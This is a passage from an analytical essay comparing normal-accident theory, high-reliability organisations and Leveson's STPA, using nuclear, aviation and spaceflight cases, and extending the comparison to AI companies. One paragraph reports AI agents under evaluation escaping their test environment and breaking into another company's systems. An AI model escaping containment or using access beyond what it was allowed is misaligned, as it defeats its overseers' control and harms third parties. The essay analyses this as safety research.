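The Thule accident involved a B-52, the kind of aircraft that had helped in 1961. Strategic Air Command kept one circling near the base so that its crew could report whether the radar was still there if the lines went dead again. *command and control*, PS Audio's essay on nuclear accidents, describes how rubber cushions blocking a heating vent on the bomber caught fire on 21 January 1968. The crew could not put out the fire, and they bailed out after the aircraft lost power. It hit the ice seven miles west of Thule with four hydrogen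 bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Wentworth passes on a second-hand recollection that the aircraft narrowly missed the building that housed the cable for the bomb alarm, a set of sensors meant to report a nuclear blast.

Sagan argues that if the bomber had hit the radar, or one of its weapons had produced a nuclear explosion, headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, and the bomb alarm might have reported an explosion. Planners expected exactly this pattern at the start of a Soviet attack. They had added the bomber to prevent a misunderstanding, but had not considered that it might crash into the radar it was watching. The Pentagon stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock after the crash, according to Arms Control Wonk.

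In a passage quoted by Milan in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety", not incompetent organisations. He adds that the military did better than anyone should reasonably have expected. According to *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan also strengthened the theory by giving more weight to two human factors: people in confusing situations can consider only a few possibilities, and groups inside an organisation protect their own interests, so lessons from accidents get lost or distorted.

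The near misses show that unplanned interactions occurred even in a very careful organisation, but they are weaker evidence that an accidental war was inevitable. Each incident stopped short of disaster, at Volk Field because one officer telephoned Duluth and another drove onto the runway. This could be due to luck or to the organisation doing its job. Sagan set out to find close calls, and nobody knows how many alarms and flights passed without incident, so his cases cannot be used to calculate a rate of near misses.

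### More guards, less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts called for more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

Sagan's first reason is common-mode error. An extra guard may be the one who helps the thieves. If one guard in 1,000 is disloyal, a force of 10 has about a 1 per cent chance of including a traitor, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10 per cent chance. Adding guards improves the defence against outsiders but also raises the chance of including a traitor, who may be able to defeat all the others. The second reason is social shirking, in which each guard watches less carefully because others are watching. The third is overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer take more risks, for instance by moving dangerous material more often.

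In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan built a simplified computer model of a security force and added guards one at a time. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. The model shows that the argument is coherent, but it does not measure how often the problem occurs at real sites.

Sagan gave a real case in *On the Brink*, his review in The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under the wing of a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews should have checked the missiles before take-off, and none noticed the warheads. Sagan's explanation is that each additional precaution makes a system more complex and its operators more confident. On this argument, a second backup can still help, but its benefit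 depends on how independent it is and on how people behave once they have it, neither of which appears in a calculation that multiplies failure rates together.

### What "inevitable" means

The word "normal" suggests a stronger claim than Perrow makes in *Normal Accidents*. He uses the term "normal accident" to describe what the system is like, and writes that it is "not a statement of frequency". He compares it to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

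Suppose a certain kind of plant has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and no reform can bring that to zero. A plant that runs for 40 years has a 0.4 per cent chance of ever having one. But if 400 such plants run for 25 years, the chance of at least one accident among them is about 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the years add up. Accidents can therefore be "inevitable" even if any one plant has an excellent record. They are inevitable in this sense whether the yearly risk is one in a hundred or one in a million, so anyone deciding whether to build a plant needs to know the actual risk.

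No system has a failure rate of exactly zero, so the claim up to this point is also true of dams and kettles. Perrow adds a claim about the remedy. In a linear system, investigators can trace an accident to a part or a practice and fix it, but in a complex and tightly coupled system, some of the remaining accidents come from combinations of failures that nobody has listed. Further effort within the same design therefore brings less and less improvement, though Perrow says that designs can change.

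Normal accidents make up a small share of failures even in his chosen industry. According to the *Book Review*, he estimated that US nuclear power produced about 3,000 event reports a year, a tenth of which described accidents, meaning damage to at least a whole subsystem. Perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of these, or 15 to 30 a year, were normal accidents, and almost none of them hurt anyone.

A catastrophe also needs bad luck. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that could have been as deadly. None was, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favourable. In the same encyclopedia article, Perrow says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not normal accidents, because people made large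 and avoidable mistakes in all four. He says the same of the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns in *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies* (The Montreal Review, 2012). By Perrow's own account, then, better management could have prevented most of the famous disasters since 1984.

Perrow's forecasts were bolder than his theory required. In 1981 he expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at US nuclear plants within five years, and gave the industry "another five or ten years of grace" before a catastrophe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still describes Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear history, and credits the reforms that followed with reducing the risk.

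The millennium bug gave Perrow another reason for caution. Many people feared that computers unable to handle the year 2000 would set off a worldwide chain of failures. Numerous systems did fail, including cash machines and power plants, but the failures stayed isolated. *Accidents, Normal* concludes that the theory suits single, hard-wired systems such as a reactor or an aircraft, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. This bears directly on Latiff's first premise, because if armed forces wire separate systems together so that each responds to the others at once, they remove the loose coupling that Perrow thought had protected the world in 2000.

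### Abandon, restrict, or tolerate and improve

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow sorts technologies into three groups by weighing how many people each could kill against how much it would cost to do without it. He does not conclude that society should give up every complex, tightly coupled system.

He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he thinks their risks outweigh any reasonable benefit. He would restrict marine transport and recombinant DNA research, which splices genes between species. The world needs marine transport but could run it much more safely, and the benefits of recombinant DNA research are large enough to justify some risk, but less than scientists were taking. He would tolerate and improve chemical plants, airlines, air traffic control, mining, fossil-fuel power stations and road travel, which already correct themselves to some degree and could be made safer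 with modest effort.

Perrow puts chemical plants and aircraft in the same corner of the chart as nuclear plants but judges them much less harshly. The chart indicates how a system is likely to fail, but his verdicts depend on how bad the worst accident could be and what the alternatives are, and his reasoning about these is more open to dispute. In 1981 he argued that the United States could easily spare nuclear power, because it supplied about 12 per cent of the country's electricity and other power stations had more than twice as much capacity idle at peak demand. But he counts only accidents and, as the *Book Review* notes, leaves out the smoke and greenhouse gases that fossil-fuel plants release in normal operation. Including them might put coal in the first group and nuclear power in the second.

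His later proposals are less drastic. He suggests making owners pay the full cost of accidents, building smaller plants, moving them away from cities, and separating parts that don't need to be close together. His example in 2001 was storing used nuclear fuel in pools on top of reactors. He saw no engineering need for this and thought a power failure could cause the pools to release radiation. Ten years later, the tsunami at Fukushima cut off the cooling to pools in that position, and crews spent days trying to get water to them with helicopters, fire engines and a concrete pump.

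## The case that well-run organisations can prevent such accidents

Perrow could find no way for an organisation to have both strict obedience and local discretion. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, thought they had found organisations that had both. They had noticed that some organisations ran hazardous technologies with far fewer accidents than a theory like Perrow's would suggest, given the complexity involved, and they set out to learn why. They came to call these high-reliability organisations.

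### The fieldwork

According to *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011), the Berkeley group first studied US air traffic control, power operations at the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. It later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The group spent much of its time watching people on ordinary days, whereas Perrow, and later Sagan, worked mostly from documents. Roberts explains in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that questionnaires were of little use because the person writing one must already know roughly what is going on.

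Aircraft carriers were the hardest case. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts followed the Enterprise and the Carl Vinson under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea, for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). One officer told them to imagine San Francisco airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side and is wet with salt water and oil. Planes would take off and land at the same time, and the crew would be 20-year-olds, half of whom had never seen an aircraft close up. On the real carriers, almost the whole crew changed about every forty months.

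The researchers measured safety relative to activity, for example by comparing collisions with the number of aircraft movements, as *The beginnings of HRO research* explains. They did not claim that these organisations were perfectly safe. The best figures concern the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Crews set four engines by hand for each landing, according to the aircraft's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can pull the hook off the aircraft, and too light a one can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. By April 1987 crews on the Enterprise had handled 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, without one recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members thought there had been six or seven serious errors in the whole fleet in twenty years.

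This is a strong record, because if the true rate had been three errors per million settings, a million settings without an error would occur only about one time in twenty. But a wrongly set engine is a component failure, so the figure is only weak evidence of how prone a carrier is to normal accidents.

### How the crews work

A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but flight operations do not follow it closely. Events can move too fast for anyone to consult a superior, so even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt flights at once if he sees a danger. Officers may criticise his judgement afterwards, but they do not punish him for a false alarm, and they often congratulate him in public if he was right. The school's answer to Perrow's dilemma is the general pattern Roberts describes, in which decisions follow rank in routine work and pass to whoever has the expertise when the pace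 rises or something goes wrong.

The checks overlap, with as many as a dozen people around the ship who may be listening while a crew sets the arresting gear, and two separate stations that repeat the settings. Experienced listeners mostly ignore what they expect to hear and react to anything that does not fit, though the talk sounds like chatter to an outsider. The four engines stand in different compartments with separate teams, so only a mistake from the control tower can affect all four. The Navy had identified this as the most likely common cause of failure and added further checks there. It had no room for spare departments, so it relied on officers and senior sailors who knew several jobs besides their own and could take over in an emergency.

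Because of the turnover, the crew trains constantly. All but the most junior people on board teach others while still learning themselves. New officers question the routines and long-serving petty officers defend them, so the crew keeps re-examining its procedures. Rochlin and colleagues think this protects a ship from the complacency of a settled workplace. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, its crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw greater risks to people and equipment. This suggests that cutting training makes a carrier less safe, though the evidence comes from one ship and the researchers judged the risk by eye.

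The rule that protects a sailor who stops flights also encourages people to report what they see, including their own mistakes. Civil aviation applies the same principle through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, an anonymous, no-fault channel for reporting errors and near misses.

La Porte and Paula Consolini described in 1991 how air traffic controllers would gather behind a colleague whose traffic was building up, to act as extra pairs of eyes. Bourrier's study of four nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon, found that staff at some plants often departed informally from procedure, while staff at others hardly ever did. She attributes the difference to how each plant had organised the work.

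Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who joined the project early, worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to turn such observations into general advice. They recommend five habits: worrying about small failures, distrusting simple explanations, closely watching front-line work, preparing to recover from surprises, and deferring to expertise over rank. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary from Finland's transport agency, presents the five as lessons from a continuing "struggle for alertness". People in these organisations assume that each day will be a bad one, and that assumption is hard to maintain when little goes wrong on most days.

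### Understanding in pieces

Latiff's central premise is that nobody fully understands how the connected parts of a military network interact. Rochlin and colleagues report the same of an aircraft carrier, writing that no one, on or off the ship, can know the content and order of every task needed to fly its aircraft safely. The Navy once tried to install a computer system called ZOG on the Carl Vinson that needed almost complete knowledge of the ship's operations to work as planned. The researchers judged that knowledge nearly impossible to obtain, because much of it had never been written down and was spread among thousands of people.

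Yet the ship worked, and if a system can be safe although nobody understands all of it, Latiff's premise is not enough to show that such a system is dangerous. Many people can each watch a part, know what normal looks like there, and tell the others when something changes. Weick's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987) proposed that an organisation has to become as complex as its technology, with enough different people, talking enough to one another, to notice the different ways the technology can go wrong.

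This answer concerns diagnosis more than prediction, and it depends on conditions that the carriers met. The watchers knew the routine from long practice, could see or hear a deviation, and had time to act on it. A network in which software passes signals between machines in milliseconds may not meet any of these conditions.

The fieldwork also provides little evidence about connections between organisations, which are Latiff's main concern. Roberts concedes that the group studied units of larger bodies and could not tell how much each unit contributed to the safety of the whole. For example, Pacific Gas and Electric ran two of the operations that the group admired, but Roberts also lists the company among the organisations that failed, because one of its gas pipelines exploded at San Bruno, California, in 2010.

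### Were the cases too easy?

The Berkeley group picked its organisations because they already had good records. Bourrier says the group wanted to find out how organisations that seemed bound to fail had avoided it, not to test a sample. That is a fair defence of the method, but it leaves open which practices produced the safety, and a researcher who studies only successful organisations may recommend practices that contributed nothing. Roberts admits the problem and illustrates it with a story, probably apocryphal, about a US Army gun crew before the Second World War. One man always stood aside with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that he was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had.

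Others doubt that these lessons apply elsewhere. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues objected that the carriers and air traffic control had unusually stable technology and few goals that competed with safety. The constant turnover of the carriers' crews answers only part of this, because the method of landing aircraft had changed only a few times in decades. The researchers also watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence, whereas Latiff is writing about crises and wars. Rochlin and colleagues themselves say that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in wartime, and that a navy proud of its "can-do" spirit is slow to admit it isn't ready.

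The most damaging objection is that these systems may not have been tightly coupled. Rochlin and colleagues note that air traffic controllers deliberately leave a wide margin by keeping aircraft five miles apart, and Perrow also thought that controllers had made their system less tightly coupled. Leveson and colleagues make the same point about aircraft carriers, which can usually delay a landing or divert the aircraft. They add that a deckhand has authority only to stop a landing, which is nearly always safe over open sea. At busy airports, however, pilots who broke off a landing have nearly hit aircraft taking off from another runway, and a missile defence crew can safely hold fire only if the alarm is false.

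On this reading, the school showed that good organisations can usefully loosen a system's coupling, but not that they can run a tightly coupled system without accidents. La Porte would not have objected much, since he regarded the work as a continuation of Perrow's. According to Bourrier, it was Sagan who presented the two as rivals, one optimistic and the other pessimistic. Perrow denied that the work continued his own, and accused the researchers of growing too close to the people they studied. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009) reports that he still maintained in 2009 that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices. He could maintain this however rare the accidents became, so a good safety record cannot settle the dispute.

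### When people report a danger and nobody acts

Sagan objected that organisations are bad at learning. People who fear blame hide errors or rewrite what happened, and military secrecy keeps the lessons of one unit from reaching another. The school replies that the organisations it studies protect people who report errors for this reason. But one of the organisations it first studied has since had a disaster even though people had reported the danger.

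On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had data showing repeated close encounters there between helicopters and aeroplanes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had neither analysed the data properly nor acted on recommendations from its own local controllers. The Washington Examiner reported that, after a near-collision in 2013, a local working group proposed moving the helicopter traffic away from the airport, but the FAA never did so.

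There were also no extra people watching for mistakes. The Washington Times (2026) reported that about ten minutes before the collision the controller told his supervisor he felt a little overwhelmed, and the supervisor did nothing to reduce his workload. ABC News' *Deadly DC plane crash was years in the making* (2025) reported that the tower's operations manager told investigators, "I don't think this accident occurred that night," and that he thought it had happened years earlier.

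The collision is weak evidence for Perrow's view, since people had foreseen the danger and described it in writing. It is stronger evidence against the view that watching for dangers and sharing information about them are enough, because the people who saw the problem had no power to move the route. A defender of high-reliability theory could say that the FAA had stopped behaving like a high-reliability organisation. But if an organisation loses that label whenever it has an accident, the label can't explain why some organisations avoid accidents. The theory can be tested only if someone judges an organisation's practices before an accident. Rochlin had a related worry about the label, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better because it describes an effort without implying that it succeeds.

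### The normalisation of deviance

The Berkeley group never counted NASA as a high-reliability organisation. NASA had expert staff, held formal reviews and routinely investigated faults, but it still lost two space shuttles. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the first loss, Challenger in 1986, to what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which repeated success makes a known warning sign seem acceptable.

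Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. After some flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the rings, which NASA's requirements did not allow. Each time, they looked for the cause and made a repair. A second ring behind the first had always held, and NASA waived the requirement. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says the agency "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". On the eve of the tenth Challenger launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying below 53°F, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, it was 36°F at lift-off. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

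Vaughan expected to find managers who had knowingly gambled, but the records showed people following the rules and believing the launch was safe. *System Effects* describes how the evidence misled them. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so a repair seemed to have worked. Unusually bad damage occurred in circumstances so odd that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually erosion was so common that engineers took it as a sign that the rocket was behaving as predicted. NASA did stop flights to fix dangers it considered clear, such as a cracked fuel duct.

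The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still have happened more than a third of the time (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38). A carrier crew can learn a good deal from a million correct settings, but NASA could learn very little from 24 flights, and even less about a launch in colder weather than any before it.

Nobody had hidden the O-ring problem. Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's layers can obscure how serious a problem is, even when everyone knows about it. NASA's pre-launch review was adversarial and open to all, but senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' analysis. Each level therefore approved a conclusion based on the same analysis, which made this a common-cause failure among people. By contrast, the overlapping checks on a carrier work because the listeners can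 hear the settings for themselves.

In 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed the craft on its return. Foam had been coming loose for years, and flights had returned safely. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission had told NASA to set up a safety office with its own money and authority. NASA created the office, but safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the programmes they oversaw. Vaughan, who worked on the Columbia investigation, also blames budget decisions by the White House and Congress for undoing some of the reforms.

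### Are AI companies drifting in the same way?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, September 2026) applies the idea to the companies building the most advanced AI. It draws four mechanisms from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

| Mechanism | Earlier case | Parallel drawn with AI companies |
|---|---|---|
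| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule kept slipping | Competition between companies, and between the US and China, makes safety work look like delay |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles came back with eroded O-rings | Staff take passed tests and uneventful releases as evidence that the next model is safe |
| Structural secrecy | Reactor operators dealt with faults informally, so others never learned of them | Safety researchers' concerns do not reach or do not sway those who decide on a release |
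| Weakened independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies write and enforce the rules for their own models |

They conclude that a company could complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster. Their remedies resemble the carriers' practices, but with more independence. Safety staff should be able to stop a release and should not report to the managers who want it. Workers should have a no-fault way to report incidents, and outside evaluators should not depend on the companies for money or access. Each new generation of models would need its own evidence of safety.

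The comparison holds best for false assurance. A new model is in effect a different machine, so millions of uneventful conversations with the old one are weak evidence of what the new one will do, much as launches in mild weather were weak evidence of what would happen in the cold. Three Mile Island also offers some support, because its crew had grown used to a hot pipe that should have warned them of the leak. The 737 MAX fits less well. Its flight-control software relied on a single sensor, but Boeing had no long run of safe flights with a known fault that could have made the fault seem normal, so the case is better evidence of weak oversight than of normalisation.

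It is also hard to say what AI companies are deviating from. NASA had a written requirement for the O-rings, and engineers could measure the erosion. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the warning signs in AI are harder to measure, and that AI has no mature standard, so industry practice becomes the baseline. The nearest equivalent to NASA's requirement is a company's own published policy on which dangers should delay a release.

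Their most recent example is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This shows that containment can fail, but Barkett and colleagues do not provide the history needed to show normalisation, in which staff noticed smaller escapes and learned to accept them. They chose three cases that ended in disaster, as the Berkeley group chose cases that did not, and they accept that cases chosen this way cannot show how often drift leads to an accident.

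Barkett and colleagues also grant that AI companies know more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. This may not help much, since NASA had the Challenger report and still repeated the pattern with Columbia. Still, they admit that the departures of safety researchers and the changes to company policies are just as consistent with organisations that are learning as with ones that are drifting. They propose checking whether the policies change when new safety evidence appears, which would suggest learning, or loosen in response to competition, which would suggest drift. The revision histories are public, but they leave that analysis to future work.

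## The case that design can keep complex systems safe

Perrow and the Berkeley group studied existing machines. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has worked on the safety of complex systems since about 1980 and focuses on their design. She agrees with Perrow that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely. But engineers decide how much of each to build into a system, and she argues that with better methods they can keep even complex systems safe.

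### Accidents in which nothing fails

In the most likely explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999, every part of the lander worked. It was descending on its engines, and its software was meant to shut them off when sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was normal, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, suggest that the people who wrote the requirements did not expect the software to be running by then. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut the engines off 40 metres above the surface.

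The handbook also describes an incident involving US Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. In a planned test, one pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software instead fired a live missile that was better placed. Apparently nobody involved knew the software could make that substitution.

Perrow defined a normal accident as several failures interacting, but in these two cases nothing had failed. Leveson therefore argues that accidents happen when nothing adequately controls how a system's parts behave and affect one another. A safety constraint is a limit on system behaviour that must hold to prevent a given loss. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. Pilots, software, managers and regulators all act as controllers that enforce such constraints, and each relies on a model of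 what it controls. When that model is wrong, a controller can do harm without malfunctioning. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) explains that in the Mars crash, wrong feedback from the legs made the computer's model wrong, so the computer sent a command that would have been right if the spacecraft had already landed.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, whereas reliability is the probability that a part will meet its specification for a given time under given conditions. If a lander has 1,000 critical parts and each is 99.9999 per cent reliable, all of them will work 99.9 per cent of the time, but the lander could still crash every time if its requirements are flawed. According to Leveson and colleagues, nuclear plants of the Chernobyl design had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures. A system with unreliable parts can also be safe, provided that no part's failure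 can put the whole system into a dangerous state.

### Leveson's case against the other two schools

Leveson and colleagues think Perrow was wrong to rate whole industries, as if every nuclear plant or spacecraft were equally complex and tightly coupled. Perrow's own figures support them, since other manufacturers' steam generators would have taken several times as long to boil dry as those at Three Mile Island. These plants all relied on the same physics, so the difference in coupling came from their design.

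Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow's chart leaves out a system's hazards. A bakery and an oil refinery both transform materials, and Perrow said the bakery was safe because its interactions were linear. Leveson and colleagues reply that a bakery would not explode however complex it became, because it contains too little energy and nothing toxic.

Perrow's argument that safeguards add complexity applies mainly to backups and protective devices, which Leveson and colleagues rank among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove functions that nobody needs, separate parts, or shape connectors so that they fit only one way. These changes often make a system simpler. Perrow later proposed similar changes, including smaller plants and more separation, so the two sides disagree less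 about the remedies than about how far designers can apply them. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not meet the system's requirements. For example, if a navy wants every ship and aircraft to share targeting data within seconds, designers cannot meet that requirement without tight coupling.

They also argue that Perrow's component failure accidents and normal accidents differ only in whether people could have anticipated the sequence of events. Whether an accident is "normal" then depends partly on how thoroughly people analysed the system beforehand, and better analysis should make such accidents less common.

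They criticise the high-reliability school for equating safety with reliability, as though nothing could go wrong if every person and part performed as expected. They also doubt that the people closest to a problem always know best. Operators who depart from procedure sometimes prevent an accident and sometimes cause one, and usually the difference is clear only in hindsight. To choose well, operators need to know the state of the whole system, and someone has to design the displays and reports that show it.

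They found only one organisation that consistently put safety first, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which had gone 45 years without losing a submarine to hull failure. SUBSAFE deals only with keeping water out and recovering from flooding, which almost never conflicts with a submarine's mission, whereas most organisations have to trade safety against other goals.

### Analysing an automatic brake

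Leveson's method for finding hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It has four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe commands, and work out what could cause them. *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) applied it to automatic emergency braking in a self-driving car. A slightly simplified version of the analysis follows.

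They began by listing losses, meaning outcomes that the people concerned cannot accept. The car might hit something that can move, hit something fixed, or injure its passengers without hitting anything. A rubbish bin was hard to classify because wind can set it rolling, so they classed objects by whether they can move, not by whether they are moving. They then listed hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One hazard is the car being closer than a minimum safe distance to the object ahead. Designers can control that distance, but not whether a child runs into the road. They then reversed each hazard to get a safety constraint. The car must keep its minimum distance, but it must also not brake so violently that it hurts the people inside, so the constraints can conflict even in this small system.

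The control structure is a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Here a braking controller commands the brakes, which slow the car. Sensors measure the car and its surroundings, and a program called a state estimator turns their readings into the speeds and positions that the controller uses. A diagram of a larger system would include managers and regulators. Leveson and Thomas say that just drawing the diagram can reveal flaws, such as warnings that go to people who have no power to act on them. Local air traffic controllers in Washington were in that position before the collision over the Potomac.

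The analysts then take each command and ask how it could create a hazard. STPA allows four ways.

| How the command is unsafe | Example for the brake | Constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller sends no command although the car is too close to stop any other way | It must command braking inside that distance |
| Given when it does harm, or in the wrong amount | It brakes hard on an empty road, or too gently for the gap | It must match the braking to a real obstacle |
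| Given at the wrong time | It brakes only after the car has passed the last point at which it could stop | It must act within a set time |
| Stopped too soon or kept on too long | It releases the brake while the car is still closing on the obstacle | It must brake until the danger has passed |

Finally they ask why the controller would behave like that. Sharma and colleagues took four blocks of the diagram (sensors, controller, brakes and car) and supposed that information was missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed at each. For each problem they considered four reasons (a failed component, a faulty power supply, a lost connection, or an attacker feeding in false readings), which made 64 combinations to check for every unsafe command. In one of their scenarios, the software miscalculates where another road user is heading, so the controller sends no command although the two paths are about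 to cross. They turned the causes into technical requirements, compared these with an existing self-driving car, and listed possible changes to its design.

### What the analysis can miss

The order of the steps matters because, as Perrow pointed out, faults can combine in more ways than anyone could check. STPA instead starts with a short list of hazards, usually no more than ten, and works back to the conditions that could produce each one. A hazard that 10,000 different combinations of faults could produce appears once on the list, and a single constraint may block all of those combinations.

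Leveson and Thomas report that, in trials, STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more. In some of the trials, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only those using STPA found its cause. This is a good kind of test, but the handbook gives no figures for it, and Leveson invented the method. The trials also counted only the causes found and did not measure whether STPA prevented accidents.

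The handbook calls the four types of unsafe command "provably complete", but the proof covers only the list of types, and an analyst can still miss an unsafe command within one of them. Sharma and colleagues found no systematic way to choose the accidents and hazards at the start, so they had to brainstorm. They also left out worn tyres, poorly maintained sensors and manufacturing defects, and assumed that the car could predict where everything around it was going, which is one of the hardest parts of driving.

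Another gap, according to Leveson and Thomas, is that a control structure does not usually show which parts are physically close together or how a fire would spread. This gap concerns Perrow more directly, because he lists proximity first among his signs of complexity, and proximity allowed oil to reach the engine room of the *Dauntless Colocotronis*. A diagram of the tanker's commands and feedback would have had no arrow from the oil tank to the engine room, so analysts would have had to find that connection some other way.

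### Nuclear command and control

Leveson sounds much more like Latiff when she writes about nuclear weapons. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she says engineers now build systems that they cannot test exhaustively and whose harmful behaviour they cannot fully anticipate before use. She expects the US military to make this problem worse by adding technology to its nuclear command system.

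She credits the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion to simple mechanical hardware and three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Isolation keeps electrical energy away from the detonators. Incompatibility means the arming signal is unlike anything a stray current could produce. Inoperability means a fire or crash disables the weapon before its barriers fail. The designers also chose not to use software. Sagan would add luck to the explanation, and the near miss at Goldsboro suggests the safety margin was sometimes narrow.

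She thinks software can be good enough when people take enough care over it. The space shuttle's flight software had very few errors because NASA supervised it closely, specified it in detail before anyone wrote code, and tested it at length. She adds that the small computer memories of the time helped by keeping programmers from adding too many features. For nuclear command, she would use hardware instead of software wherever possible and keep critical systems physically disconnected from other networks. She would also exclude AI, because she sees no prospect of anyone showing that it is trustworthy. She doubts that the Pentagon will show this restraint.

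She doesn't think simplicity is enough, though. She expects that designers will no longer be able to keep software out of critical functions, and that leaders will not accept systems too simple to do what is wanted. She advises cutting complexity as far as possible and analysing what remains with stronger methods.

The paper's main evidence that this can work comes from missile defence. In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency was about to deploy a system that joined ship-borne sensors, early-warning radars, command centres and interceptor missiles. Many of these had been separate projects, and each had its own safety programme. Steven Pereira, Grady Lee and Jeffrey Howard used STPA to look for ways in which the combination could launch an interceptor by mistake. They published their examples using a fictional version of the system. In it, a fire control computer sends a "fire enable" command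 that makes a launch station ready to accept orders to launch. They found several ways for it to do so when there was no threat:

- Operators could switch off all the rules that retire old radar tracks. The computer would then always count a target as active, and one mistaken entry by an operator would send the command.
- Crews tested the system with simulated missiles. If someone connected real ones, there was a brief interval before the computer learned of the change, and a test command sent in that interval would reach live weapons.
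- "Fire enable" and "fire disable" travelled on separate channels. If the first was delayed, the two could arrive in reverse order, and the station would stay enabled after the computer had identified the target as friendly.

None of these paths would have led to a missile launch without further errors, and the first two needed no component to fail. They are the best evidence so far for Latiff's premise that nobody fully understands how joined weapons interact, because the safety programmes for the separate elements were not enough to deal with them. But three analysts found them before the system was in service, which is evidence against the stronger claim that nobody could understand such interactions. It is unknown how many other paths the analysts missed.

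### Guarding a controller that nobody can analyse

Analysts using STPA have to work out what would make a controller give a bad command, and for a neural network they may be unable to tell. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way around this in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Engineers often try to make software more reliable by having several teams write different versions of a program. According to class slides by Foo, Sha found that such diversity can help or hurt reliability, and that what matters is having one simple, reliable part that can keep the critical functions going.

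Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to prove correct. They run the fast one in a sealed compartment where it can rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A small verified program then checks whether the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast program has bugs. The scheme is practical because checking is much easier than sorting. Checking a million items takes 999,999 comparisons, while a simple method of sorting them can take about 500 billion.

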